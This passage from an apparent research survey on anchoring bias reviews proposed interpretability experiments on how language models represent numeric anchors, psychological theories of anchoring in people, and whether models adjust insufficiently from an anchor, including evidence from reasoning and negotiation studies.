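If the typical estimate is 12 kg after the anchor and 8 kg in the control, the shift is ln(12/8), or 0.41.

The models should write their own answers, because the options that Owusu and colleagues offered always included the anchor. The score should also cover the complete number, because a change inside the model can affect later digits without affecting the first. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (*Beyond the Readout*, 2026) found directions in Gemma4-12B-it that hold a result while the model is still writing its first digit. When two results shared a first digit, swapping these directions left that digit unchanged and redirected the next one in 78 percent of cases.

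### Changing how the anchor looks

One test is to write the slot machine's number in words, such as "one hundred and fourteen", which changes the tokens but not the size. Anchoring should persist if the number shifts the model's internal estimate of the quantity, and disappear if the model is copying digits. A weaker effect would fit both explanations, because models read number words less reliably than numerals. When Levy and Geva applied digit probes trained only on numerals to the words from "zero" to "fifty", the probes were right just 69 percent of the time at the best layer.

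One experiment could state the same weight in different units. The slot machine's number has no unit, so this test needs a different sentence, such as "A crate next door weighs 114 kg" or "A crate next door weighs 0.114 tonnes". If the model converts both measurements to a common scale of weight, the two versions should raise the pelican estimate equally. If it responds to the numeral alone, the version with 0.114 should lower the estimate.

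Only equal shifts would be informative here, because a shifted representation could also use a line that represents numerals without their units. Sasaki and colleagues give some reason to expect this. When two lengths were nearly equal, which numeral was larger and which unit was larger together predicted 76 percent of the variance in Qwen3-4B's preferences, while the true difference in length predicted 2 percent.

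Comparing the effects of three anchors with the same number of digits, 101, 199 and 201, could show whether an anchor's size or its first digit influences a model's estimate. The anchors 199 and 201 differ by 1 percent but begin with different digits, while 101 and 199 begin with the same digit but differ by a factor of almost two. If size matters, 199 and 201 should have the same effect. If a model that writes numbers digit by digit copies the anchor's first token, 101 and 199 should raise the probability of an answer beginning with 1 by the same amount.

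This test needs a lot of data. If the anchor contributes 10 percent of the estimate's position on a logarithmic line, raising the anchor from 101 to 199 raises the estimate by only 7 percent. If individual answers typically vary by a factor of two, detecting that difference 80 percent of the time takes about 1,600 answers per anchor, whereas Huang and colleagues collected 100. With open models, the experimenter can avoid sampling by calculating the probability of each complete answer.

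Comparing Llama with Qwen gives weak evidence about tokenization because the models differ in much more than their tokenizers. A cleaner test would give Llama the number 114 either as its usual single token or as the tokens "1", "1" and "4". Copying should favour a leading 1 only in the split version. However, the split version is unusual input for Llama, which could by itself weaken any effect.

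A multiple-choice version could omit 114 from the answer options but include several numbers above and below it, so that an attention head that matches text would find no match among the options.

### Blocking the route

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced attention knockout, a way to cut the connection between two positions. The experimenter sets the attention score for the chosen connection to minus infinity before the head turns its scores into weights. That connection's weight becomes zero, and the head divides its attention among the remaining tokens.

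"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tested attention knockout on facts such as who owns Beats Music. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject, in a band of middle-to-upper layers, cut the probability of the model's answer by up to 60 percent. Researchers can restore clean values to find where useful information is, then use knockouts to find which attention connections the model needs to move it.

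In the pelican example, the obvious test is to stop the answer position from attending to the anchor, 114. The block must stay in place while the model writes every digit, or later digits could still draw on the anchor. It must also cover the right layers. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), blocking access to the trigger words only in late layers had no effect, because attention had already moved the information elsewhere.

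The anchor can also affect the answer indirectly, through the words of the question. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that information about a prompt's subject had spread to the words after it. A second block should therefore stop "pelican" and the rest of the question from attending to 114, and a third should combine the first two. If the second block removes most of the shift, the anchor probably changes what the model retrieves about pelicans. If the first block removes most of it, the result is ambiguous, because attention heads could move either the token 114 or its size to the answer position.

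Blocking every later position in every layer would settle nothing, because this must remove the anchor's effect on all three accounts.

### Swapping one part of the number

A *subspace swap* can test what the heads carry. The experimenter runs the prompt with 114 and again with a donor number, say 914, and calculates

new vector = old vector + the part of (donor vector − old vector) along the chosen directions.

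If the chosen directions encode only size, the new vector should combine the size of 914 with the digits of 114. If the shifted representation account is right, the pelican estimate should then rise almost as much as it does after a real 914. If the heads copy tokens, the model should still favour 114. Swapping only the digit circles should reverse both predictions. The swap has to happen before attention reads the anchor, which is why Levy and Geva made their digit edits at layer 3.

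The helix contains a line as well as circles, so swapping all of it would mix the two predictions. A finer test could use anchors below 100, the range in which Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix. The numbers 84 and 24 differ only on the line and the period-100 circle, while 84 and 87 are close in size but differ on all the circles with shorter periods.

These swaps could miss much of what a newer model uses. Juan and colleagues found that the most wave-like directions recovered 84 percent of the effect of their full set in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 23 percent in Gemma4-12B-it. Directions learned on sums may also work poorly in a sentence about a slot machine. Even reusing them between text and image versions of the same sums recovered only 53 percent of the effect.

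Another swap is the most direct test of the shifted representation account. The experimenter leaves the 114 in the prompt but resets the size component at the answer position to its value in the control run. If the anchor works by raising an internal estimate, the shift in the model's answer should disappear.

### What each account predicts

The predictions in the co-occurrence column assume the model has learned that numbers near each other in text tend to be similar in size. If it has learned only that tokens recur, the co-occurrence and transport explanations make the same predictions.

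| Test | Shifted representation | Transport of tokens | Co-occurrence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write 114 in words | Most of the shift remains | Most of it disappears | Some remains | Proposal |
| 114 kg or 0.114 tonnes | Equal shifts, if the model converts units | Shift follows the numeral | Depends on how texts mix units | Proposal |
| Anchors 101, 199, 201 | 199 and 201 act alike | 101 and 199 favour the same first digit | 199 and 201 act alike | Proposal |
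| Split 114 into three tokens | Little change | Favours a leading 1 instead of 114 | Little change | Proposal |
| Leave 114 out of the options | Higher options still gain | Little or no gain | Higher options still gain | Proposal |
| Block answer position from 114 | Some shift may remain, through "pelican" | Most of it disappears | No separate prediction | Run on factual recall |
| Swap the anchor's size | Estimate follows the new size | Little change | No separate prediction | Related swaps run on comparisons |
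| Swap the anchor's digits | Little change | Answer follows the new digits | No separate prediction | Digit edits run on arithmetic |
| Swap the helix's short circles | Little change | Answer's last digits may change | No separate prediction | Whole helix run on arithmetic |
| Reset size at the answer | Shift disappears | 114 stays more likely | No separate prediction | Proposal |

The co-occurrence explanation makes no separate prediction for the interventions, since training on text could produce any of these mechanisms. Changing the training text would be a better test. Fu and colleagues have already trained models on documents with randomly drawn numbers, and giving those models anchored questions would show whether ordinary number patterns are necessary for anchoring. The models are small, so the questions would have to be easy.

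### Controls

Every intervention needs its own unanchored baseline. Suppose the estimates are 12 kg with the anchor and 8 kg without it, and a block changes them to 10 and 9. The shift, measured as the natural log of the ratio between the two estimates, falls from 0.41 to 0.11, a 74 percent reduction. An experimenter who compared the new 10 with the old 8 would report a 45 percent reduction, because the block also raised the unanchored estimate.

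The block itself disturbs the model, so the experimenter should also cut other connections in the same layers, such as those to "slot" and "machine". *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) used this kind of control, with ten types of connection and windows of four layers.

The usual control for a swap is to swap a random set of directions instead. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, a random direction captures on average only 1/4,096 of the squared difference between two runs, so swapping it changes almost nothing, and any chosen direction seems important by comparison. Juan and colleagues used a stricter control, drawing their random directions from those along which the vectors actually vary. Making the random change as large as the one being tested would be stricter still. As another good control, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in shuffled order and found that this helix had no effect on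 the answers.

If the experimenter pushes a vector along a direction instead of swapping part of it, the strength of the push should be a fixed fraction of the vector's length. Wu and colleagues, who also studied the number-tuned neurons, found that the same nominal strength ranged from 12 to 27 percent of that length across Qwen3 models. They chose the layer and strength using one set of concepts and tested them on another. Very strong pushes damaged the output.

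A smaller average shift doesn't prove that the estimates have improved. When Zhang and colleagues removed single heads from a vision-language model, most removals just moved its slant estimates from one frequently given value to another. The full distribution of pelican weight estimates would show whether the same thing had happened here.

### A swap can create its own pathway

A subspace swap can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that returns its input. For an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is

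0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit.

The output ignores the first unit and the second is normally always 0, so only the third carries the input to the output. Suppose we take a run with input 1 and swap in values from a run with input 5, but only along the diagonal between the first two units. The units become 3, 2 and 1, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1, or 5. The swap gets this result by using the first unit to make the second nonzero, so it can seem to have found where the network stores its input when it hasn't.

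They found something similar in GPT-2 Small, which had to predict who received the milk in a sentence about Mary and John. Swapping the entire hidden state of one MLP strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8 percent, but swapping a single learned direction within it weakened that preference by 47 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, the effect fell to 13.5 percent.

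In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) regard such effects as facts about how networks represent information rather than as illusions. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the learned MLP directions changed the model's choice of name in at most 4.2 percent of cases. Their main objection is that the third unit in the toy network would also fail the check, because removing the ignored part cuts the unit's effect by 80 percent.

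That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length 1. If we rescale that direction to length 1, the output is 5, the full effect. But the misleading diagonal also gives 5 after the same treatment, so we can't use this check to distinguish the two in this network.

Makelov and colleagues argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the problem, and the direction they learned there kept most of its effect under the same check. But swapping along that direction had a larger effect than swapping the whole vector, 141 percent against 124 percent. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of a vector's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole vector, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the vector has an opposing effect.

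Training methods that reward a larger effect select for such parts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping along one learned direction just before the output moved the model's assessment of a film three times as far as swapping the whole vector did. Training the direction to match the whole vector's effect instead removed most of the excess. The size, digit and helix swaps in the pelican experiment should therefore be compared with a whole-vector swap at the same position and layer. If swapping in only the size part of the vector for 914 moved the estimate further than swapping in the whole vector, the larger effect would not be stronger evidence for a number line.

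### A direction may track probability instead of size

Even a direction that reliably changes answers may not represent what the experimenter intended. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that many directions labelled "correct" or "safe" track the probability the model already assigns to an answer.

One study separated whether an answer was correct from how probable the model found it. In Gemma-3-4B, the researchers built a direction meant to favour correct answers and applied it unchanged to different questions. It favoured whichever answer had started out more probable, whether it was correct or wrong. In another test, they trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the one the model found more probable. These probes could still pick out correct answers to new questions.

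Yu and colleagues did not study numbers, so it is unclear whether their result extends to size. But the same error could occur in an anchoring experiment, because an anchor changes both the size of the likely answers and their probabilities. A direction found by subtracting control vectors from anchored ones could reflect either change.

The pelican experiment could test this with two groups of questions. Before any push, the model would find the larger of two plausible answers more probable in the first group, and the smaller one more probable in the second. Pushing along a direction that represents size should raise the estimates in both groups, while pushing along one that tracks probability should raise them in the first group and lower them in the second.

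## How do psychologists explain anchoring in people?

Psychologists disagree mainly about what the anchor affects when people make an estimate. It could set their starting point, bring particular facts or numbers to mind, or change how they use a scale such as kilograms. To tell these theories apart, psychologists change the anchor, the question or the conditions in which people answer.

### Starting at the anchor and stopping too early

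In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people in their wheel-of-fortune experiment adjusted too little, upwards from 10 or downwards from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. But the experimenters had told everyone to reach an estimate "by moving upward or downward from the given number", so the result can't show that people adjust when nobody asks them to.

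Their second demonstration had no such instruction and no outside anchor. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. The other saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median estimate of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The first three numbers multiply to 336 in descending order and to 6 in ascending order. If students multiplied a few numbers and then extrapolated too little, both groups would estimate too low, and the ascending group would estimate lower.

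Tversky and Kahneman also applied the theory to probabilities. In an experiment by Bar-Hillel, most people preferred betting on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red to betting on an event with a 50 percent chance. The chance of drawing seven reds in a row is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. People may start from 90 percent and adjust down too little, although they could make the same mistake without adjusting from any number.

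By 2001, many psychologists doubted that people adjust from anchors at all. Epley and Gilovich (2001), in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, argued that people do, but only from anchors they think of themselves. For example, someone estimating the freezing point of vodka may start with that of water, 0 °C, know that it is too high and adjust downward. When participants explained how they reached their answers, they mentioned adjustment only when they had come up with the anchor themselves.

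In two further experiments, participants nodded or shook their heads while answering. The idea was that nodding would make people readier to accept a value, so they would stop adjusting sooner. Those who nodded gave answers closer to the anchor than those who shook their heads, but again only when they had come up with the anchor themselves.

*The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006) proposed that people stop adjusting too early because they settle on the first value that seems plausible. Someone who thinks vodka could freeze anywhere between −10 and −40 °C will come down from 0 and stop near −10 rather than in the middle of the range. They would go further only if they were able and willing to look for a better answer, so effort, incentives and warnings about anchoring should all reduce the bias.

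These predictions have not held up well. *Replicating Epley and Gilovich* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2022) reports three replications with 653 people in total. Anchoring was robust, but its strength didn't depend on whether people enjoyed effortful thinking, were doing a second task at the same time, or had been warned. Norris (2019) repeated the warning experiment, which originally had only 48 participants, with groups of 207, 195 and 197 people and found no consistent benefit.

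The division between the two kinds of anchor is doubtful too. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, 2010) found that people who were motivated to be accurate moved further from an anchor if they were sure which way to go, whether they had come up with the anchor themselves or the experimenter had given it to them. Someone who isn't sure whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles may think harder and move back towards 2,000. If some people do this while others move further away, the average hardly changes, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that nobody adjusted.

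### Does more time reduce anchoring?

If people move away from the anchor step by step, a deadline should catch some of them partway. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, wrote this down as a formula. After t seconds, the distance moved is

adjustment = (t ÷ pause, rounded down) × strength,

where "pause" is the time each step takes and "strength" is its size. The adjustment stops growing once a person has taken a certain number of steps. With steps of 200 km every 2 seconds and a limit of five steps, a person has moved 400 km after 5 seconds and 1,000 km after 10. A 5-second deadline would leave the estimate 600 km closer to the anchor than it would otherwise have been.

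The team tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no effect of time pressure in any of them. The pooled correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02 (95 percent confidence interval −0.045 to 0.086).

Some of the four studies test the theory better than others. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after being given anchors of half or twice the true length. Anchoring was very strong, with estimates averaging 1,567 km longer after the high anchors. Half the participants had about two minutes for 30 rivers, and most of them got through 12 to 17, or roughly 7 to 10 seconds per river. The group without a limit answered nearly all 30 in a median of 266 seconds, or about 9 seconds per river. So the limit may have made people answer fewer questions without making them answer faster. They also didn't report feeling more rushed.

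The second and third studies used new response formats, a visual scale and a choice between two answers, and anchoring mostly disappeared. Researchers can't learn whether time reduces anchoring from a study in which none occurs.

The fourth is the strongest. It had 368 participants and used three of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, including the top speed of a house cat. The deadline cut the average response time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds, and anchoring was no stronger. One weakness is that the team had to exclude 52 people in the hurried group who missed the deadline, and slow responders may be the people whose adjustment a deadline would interrupt.

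Röseler and colleagues conclude that psychologists should discard the current version of the theory, but they don't reject the idea of adjustment. They suggest that people may move away from the anchor and then back towards it, so extra time wouldn't necessarily take them further from it. This is plausible but much harder to refute, because a theory that allows movement in both directions no longer predicts how a deadline will affect people's estimates.

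A newer experiment gives the older theory more support. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* varied many conditions at once in a preregistered design with 1,968 people. Giving people a second task while they estimated made anchoring stronger, as expected if adjusting takes effort. This conflicts with the earlier replications, for no obvious reason. Incentives had little or no effect, and the same was true of telling people whether the true value was above or below the anchor. These two results don't necessarily contradict Simmons and colleagues, who claimed that motivation matters when people know the direction. Both factors could have a small effect on average and still matter in combination.

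### Facts that fit the anchor

The main rival theory is *selective accessibility*, which Strack and Mussweiler proposed in 1997. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 5,000 miles, people first consider whether it might be 5,000 miles long. They look for facts that fit, such as the number of states it passes through, and these facts are still on their minds when they make their own estimate. Because the anchor changes which facts they recall, it can affect their estimate even if they don't start at 5,000 and work down.

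Strack and Mussweiler tested this in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* by treating the anchor like a prime, a stimulus that makes related ideas easier to recall. A prime should have more effect if the ideas it brings to mind are useful for the next question. In their first study, people compared one dimension of the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin, such as its height, with an anchor. The anchor affected later estimates of that dimension more than estimates of another, such as its width. In a second study, estimates could even move away from the anchor if the next question was about a sufficiently different object.

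The third study used impossible anchors. People judged whether Gandhi had died before or after the age of 9, or before or after the age of 140, and then estimated his age at death. Their estimates averaged about 50 after the low anchor and 67 after the high one. People took longer to give their estimates after impossible anchors. This fits the theory, because anyone can reject 140 without thinking about Gandhi and has to start recalling facts about him afterwards. But if people recalled few facts about Gandhi while rejecting it, it isn't clear why the anchor still affected their estimates.

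The most serious objection is to the claim that anchors bring matching facts to mind. If a high anchor does this, people who have just considered a high price for a car should, for instance, recognise the names of expensive cars more quickly. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) report that they could not reproduce a central result of this kind. Bahník also found that anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor's value. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues regard the theory as falsified because of these two papers.

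The best defense of selective accessibility comes from a prediction that the other theories would not obviously make. Anyone estimating New York's summer temperature will think of hot days anyway, so a high anchor shouldn't add much. In *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, people who had compared the city's yearly average with a high anchor gave higher estimates for winter but not for summer. It is hard to see why adjusting from the anchor would produce this difference. But the result can't make up for the missing evidence about recall, and the metastudy's results fit adjustment better than selective accessibility.

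### The numeral itself

Wong and Kwong (2000), in *Is 7300 m equal to 7.3 km?*, found that people gave higher estimates after the anchor "7300 m" than after "7.3 km", even though the distances are equal. Selective accessibility doesn't predict this difference, because the same distance should bring the same facts to mind in either unit. The simplest explanation is that people kept the numeral in mind, and 7,300 is much larger than 7.3.

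*Numeric priming* is the idea that a number someone has recently seen comes to mind easily and can influence an estimate even if it has nothing to do with the question. Wilson and colleagues' study with the number 1,930 and the phone book is evidence for this. In another of their studies, people copied out pages of numbers, supposedly for a different purpose, and then estimated how many students would get cancer. Those who had copied five pages of large numbers gave higher estimates.

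Other psychologists have struggled to find such effects. Brewer and Chapman called the basic anchoring effect fragile in *The Fragile Basic Anchoring Effect* (2002), and the evidence since then supports that description. In *Incidental environmental anchors*, Critcher and Gilovich (2008) reported that a number in a product's name influenced estimates of its sales, with group averages differing by 0.30 standard deviations. When the large replication project Many Labs 2 repeated the study, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.09.

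If the numbers had no effect, a randomly chosen person from the high-number group would give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person from the low-number group 50 percent of the time. If estimates follow bell curves, the figure is 58 percent for the original effect and 51 percent for the replication.

*Seemingly incidental anchoring* (Dogerlioglu-Demir and Koçaş, 2014) found that numbers in the surroundings changed how much people were willing to pay. Studies that tested restaurant names such as Studio 97 did not reproduce this either, and Shanks and colleagues concluded from them that anchoring requires people to think explicitly about the anchor.

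A defender of numeric priming could accept that conclusion, since Wilson and colleagues had already said that people have to pay attention to the number. Wong and Kwong's participants must have paid attention to 7,300 m if they had to compare something with it before answering. The stronger claim, that numbers influence us merely by being around, is harder to defend.

### A distorted scale

All these theories assume that the anchor changes what people think about the object. Frederick and Mochon suggested in 2012 that it may only change how they use the response scale. In their best-known example, people who first estimated a raccoon's weight in pounds gave lower estimates for a giraffe than people who had not. On this *scale distortion* account, people picture the same giraffe, but 1,000 pounds seems heavier after they have thought about a few dozen pounds, so a smaller number seems heavy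 enough.

Researchers can test this by asking people to pick an object that weighs about as much as a giraffe, instead of estimating its weight in pounds. If the raccoon only affects how people use pounds, it should make no difference to the object they pick. If it brings small animals or light weights to mind and changes what people believe about the giraffe, it should affect this answer too.

Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested the theory that anchors work by distorting the scale. Under this theory, an anchor's effect should be brief, because the next number a person considers on the same scale will distort it again. Bahník had people compare thirteen objects with thirteen random anchors, all on one scale, before estimating any of them. The last few anchors should then have affected every estimate in much the same way. Instead, the estimate for each object moved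 towards the anchor it had been compared with.

People must therefore have linked each anchor to its object in a way that lasted through a dozen other numbers. Scale distortion can't explain that, but it could still affect a judgment that directly follows another, as with the raccoon and the giraffe. The usual comparative procedure also puts the anchor directly before the estimate, so both processes could contribute there.

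### Stopping early as a sensible use of time

Stopping adjustment early may be a good decision if thinking takes significant time or effort. Lieder and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, worked out how someone with limited time should estimate a number. Each further adjustment takes as much time as the one before but reduces the expected error by less. At some point another adjustment is no longer worth the time, so the person should stop even though the estimate is still biased toward the anchor.

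In a made-up example, a person starts from an anchor 64 km from the right answer, and each step halves the remaining distance. The person loses 1 point for every kilometre of error and 5 points for every step. The first four steps would reduce the error by 32, 16, 8 and 4 km. The fourth would save only 4 points and lose 5, so the person should stop after three, with 8 km still to go.

| Cost of 1 km of error | Cost of a step | Best number of steps | Remaining bias |
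|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5 points | 3 | 8 km |
| 1 point | 10 points | 2 | 16 km |
| 2 points | 5 points | 4 | 4 km |

The model therefore predicts that people will adjust less when the penalty for taking time is high, and more when the penalty for errors is high. *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018) tested both predictions in two experiments that penalized people for taking time and for making errors. People behaved as predicted, whether they came up with the anchor themselves or the experimenter gave it to them. The model also accounts for ten known anchoring phenomena, including why motivation seemed to have different effects with the two kinds of anchor.

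Röseler, Incerti and colleagues object that these experiments differed so much from the usual procedure that it is hard to say whether the effects count as anchoring. Their own null results with deadlines are also a problem for the model, since less time should mean fewer steps. However, people in a hurry might take the same steps faster, which Röseler and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of some earlier tests. The small effect of incentives in the metastudy is harder to reconcile with the model, unless the rewards were too small to motivate another step.

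The model explains why someone who starts at a number might sensibly stay near it, but not why they would start at a number from a wheel of fortune when their own first guess would usually be a better place to begin. I find this gap more troubling than the other two.

### How large and how reliable is the effect?

The basic finding has held up despite the dispute over theories. Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 effect sizes in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, 1,280 of which compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884, and it remained large after they allowed for extensive publication bias. If we again assume a bell curve, a random person from the high-anchor group would give a higher estimate than one from the low-anchor group about 72 percent of the time.

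The effects behind that average vary widely. About 94 percent of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error, so 0.825 is a poor guide to any particular experiment. Effects were smaller or absent for incidental anchors, random numbers and anchors from a different dimension than the estimate. This counts against the simplest form of numeric priming, because a numeral should come to mind just as easily whether it refers to metres or dollars.

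Schley and Weingarten also found smaller effects in studies that offered incentives, whereas the metastudy found little or no difference. The metastudy is stronger evidence on this point because it varied the incentives itself. Studies that pay for accuracy may differ from other studies in many ways, and a meta-analysis can't fully separate these differences from the effect of the incentives. Both the meta-analysis and the metastudy found that less informative anchors have less effect, and the metastudy found less anchoring in people who felt they knew more about the subject.

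Anchoring has a weaker effect on prices than studies of general-knowledge questions might suggest. *Anchoring in economics* combined 53 studies of how much people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it. The overall effect was moderate, and smaller than in the early studies that made the finding famous.

Averages in published papers also don't show the individual answers. *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) therefore combines the original data from 96 studies in a common format, with one estimate per row. Anyone can use the data to recalculate an effect, or to check whether people who follow the anchor on one question also follow it on the next.

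People apparently don't differ in their susceptibility to anchoring consistently enough to measure. Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that the usual scores of individual susceptibility are unreliable. A score that is mostly noise can't correlate strongly with anything, so the failure to find a link between anchoring and enjoying effortful thinking is weak evidence that no link exists. This unreliability doesn't explain the null results for warnings and second tasks, because the experimenters assigned people to conditions and compared whole groups.

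## Do models adjust insufficiently from an anchor, as people are said to?

Insufficient adjustment is a claim about how someone reaches an estimate, so a shift toward the anchor isn't enough to establish it. Suppose a model estimates a pelican's weight at 20 kg after the slot machine stops on 114, and at 8 kg otherwise. It adjusted insufficiently only if it started at 114 and worked down, say through 60 and 35, before stopping at 20. It could instead have recalled 8 kg and moved up, or mixed the two numbers in a single operation.

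To count as adjustment, a process in a model should start at the anchor, pass through values in between, and stop while further steps would still have taken it further from the anchor. The last condition is the easiest to test, because anchoring should then weaken if the process runs for longer and strengthen if it is cut short. Such a process could take place across the layers of a single *forward pass* (one run through the whole network, which yields one token) or in the text that some models write before they answer.

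### Layer by layer

A model's layers build up a prediction gradually, which sounds a little like adjustment. Experimenters can follow this process by taking the vector at the answer position after, for example, layer 10 and converting it into token probabilities, skipping the later layers. If the model were adjusting, these probabilities would favor numbers near 114 in early layers and shift to smaller numbers in later ones.

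No published study appears to have reported such readings for an anchored estimate. The nearest evidence comes from Shalankin's vision-language models, where the printed number usually became readable well before the score was most readable. This order is consistent with adjustment, but a model can represent the anchor without using it as a first estimate.

The transformer's design also doesn't match the theory well. The vector at the answer position starts out as the vector for the last token of the prompt, perhaps a question mark, and has no information about 114 until attention adds it. An estimate could start at the anchor only if that information arrived before any information about pelicans. The model also can't stop adjusting early, because Llama-3.1-8B runs all 32 layers for every token. At most, it could run out of layers before the estimate has moved far enough. A model like Ouro-1.4B,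 which can repeat its layers up to four times, would allow a direct test of whether extra passes weaken anchoring.

Some indirect evidence comes from DoLa, the decoding method that contrasts an early layer's predictions with the final ones. If later layers move the estimate away from the anchor, DoLa should exaggerate that movement. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the average index on comparative questions fell from 0.394 to 0.369 or 0.377 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.463 to 0.420 or 0.393 in Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the early layers used. These changes are small, and the relative error on incidental questions rose in both models, so this is weak evidence at best.

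### Reasoning that mentions the anchor

Anyone can at least read the steps in written reasoning. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 mentions the anchor more often on anchored questions, and they infer from this that other information in the reasoning dilutes the anchor's early influence.

Counting mentions of the anchor can't show whether a model adjusts from it, because reasoning that dismisses 2,500 fjords as irrelevant counts the same as reasoning that starts at 2,500 and works down. A better analysis would list every candidate value in the order it appears, then check whether the first is the anchor and whether the later ones move steadily away from it.

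The lower anchoring rates of reasoning models are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o did almost as well as DeepSeek-R1 on SynAnchors without writing out its reasoning first, and the models differ in size and knowledge.

*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison, since one of its reasoning models, QwQ, was developed from Qwen2.5. In its simulated price negotiations over 161 items from Craigslist, the buyer again scored 1 for paying its target price and 0 for paying its maximum. The table shows how many points the buyer lost when the seller used anchoring.

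| Buyer | Loss without a warning | Loss when warned about anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

One item was an apartment for which the seller wanted $2,550 and the buyer $1,530. For that apartment, QwQ's advantage over Qwen2.5 without a warning would be worth about $107. But o1 did no better than GPT-4o unless it was warned what the seller was doing. If longer reasoning simply meant more adjustment, it should have helped o1 with or without the warning. Perhaps the reasoning mainly helped o1 use the warning.

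Some negotiations don't look like insufficient adjustment. In one pair of conversations about the apartment, GPT-4o as the seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150, then opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The opening price was $200 higher in the second conversation, but the final price was $300 higher. A buyer who starts $200 higher and adjusts towards the same value should end up at most $200 higher. This is only one pair, so the result may be chance.

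### A path that only looks like adjustment

Negotiations do produce a visible series of prices that starts at the anchor and stops partway. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), the final price in games between two copies of GPT-4 correlated strongly with the first offer (rank correlation 0.72). Both players tended to split the difference between the last two offers.

Splitting the difference produces an anchoring effect by arithmetic alone. If the seller opens at $100, the buyer replies with $50 and every later offer is halfway between the previous two, the next offers are $75, $62.50 and $68.75, and they approach $66.67. If the seller opens at $130 and the buyer still replies with $50, the offers approach $76.67. Raising the opening price by $30 therefore raises the final price by $10, even if neither player's opinion of the item's value has changed.

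The models' offers don't always move in one direction either. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes smaller models, such as GPT-4o-mini, that offered a price as the buyer and then made lower offers.

### Does more thinking help?

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two models. The table gives the percentage of questions that counted as anchored.

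| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B, comparative | Llama-3.1-8B, incidental | Qwen2.5-7B, comparative | Qwen2.5-7B, incidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 29.0 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| Ask it to think carefully | 38.3 | 34.3 | 46.7 | 37.5 |
| Add a background fact | 43.3 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| Ask it to rethink its answer | 36.7 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
| Ask it to set its own criteria first | 19.0 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 50.0 |
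| Fine-tune it on unbiased answers | 38.3 | 25.0 | 43.3 | 27.5 |

Asking a model to rethink its answer is the closest equivalent to giving it another adjustment step. On comparative questions, this made almost no difference to Llama and raised Qwen's count of anchored questions from 26 out of 60 to 33, whereas insufficient adjustment predicts a decrease.

The most successful prompt for comparative questions asked the model how it would judge the matter without a reference value, and let it write up to 128 tokens before answering again. This gives the model a different starting point, so the prompt's success is weak evidence about whether the model had been adjusting from the anchor. The prompt didn't help with incidental questions, where the measure is less reliable. The background facts may have caused problems themselves. The fact given for a question about plastic packaging in British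 homes, that there are about 27.8 million households, added another number to the prompt.

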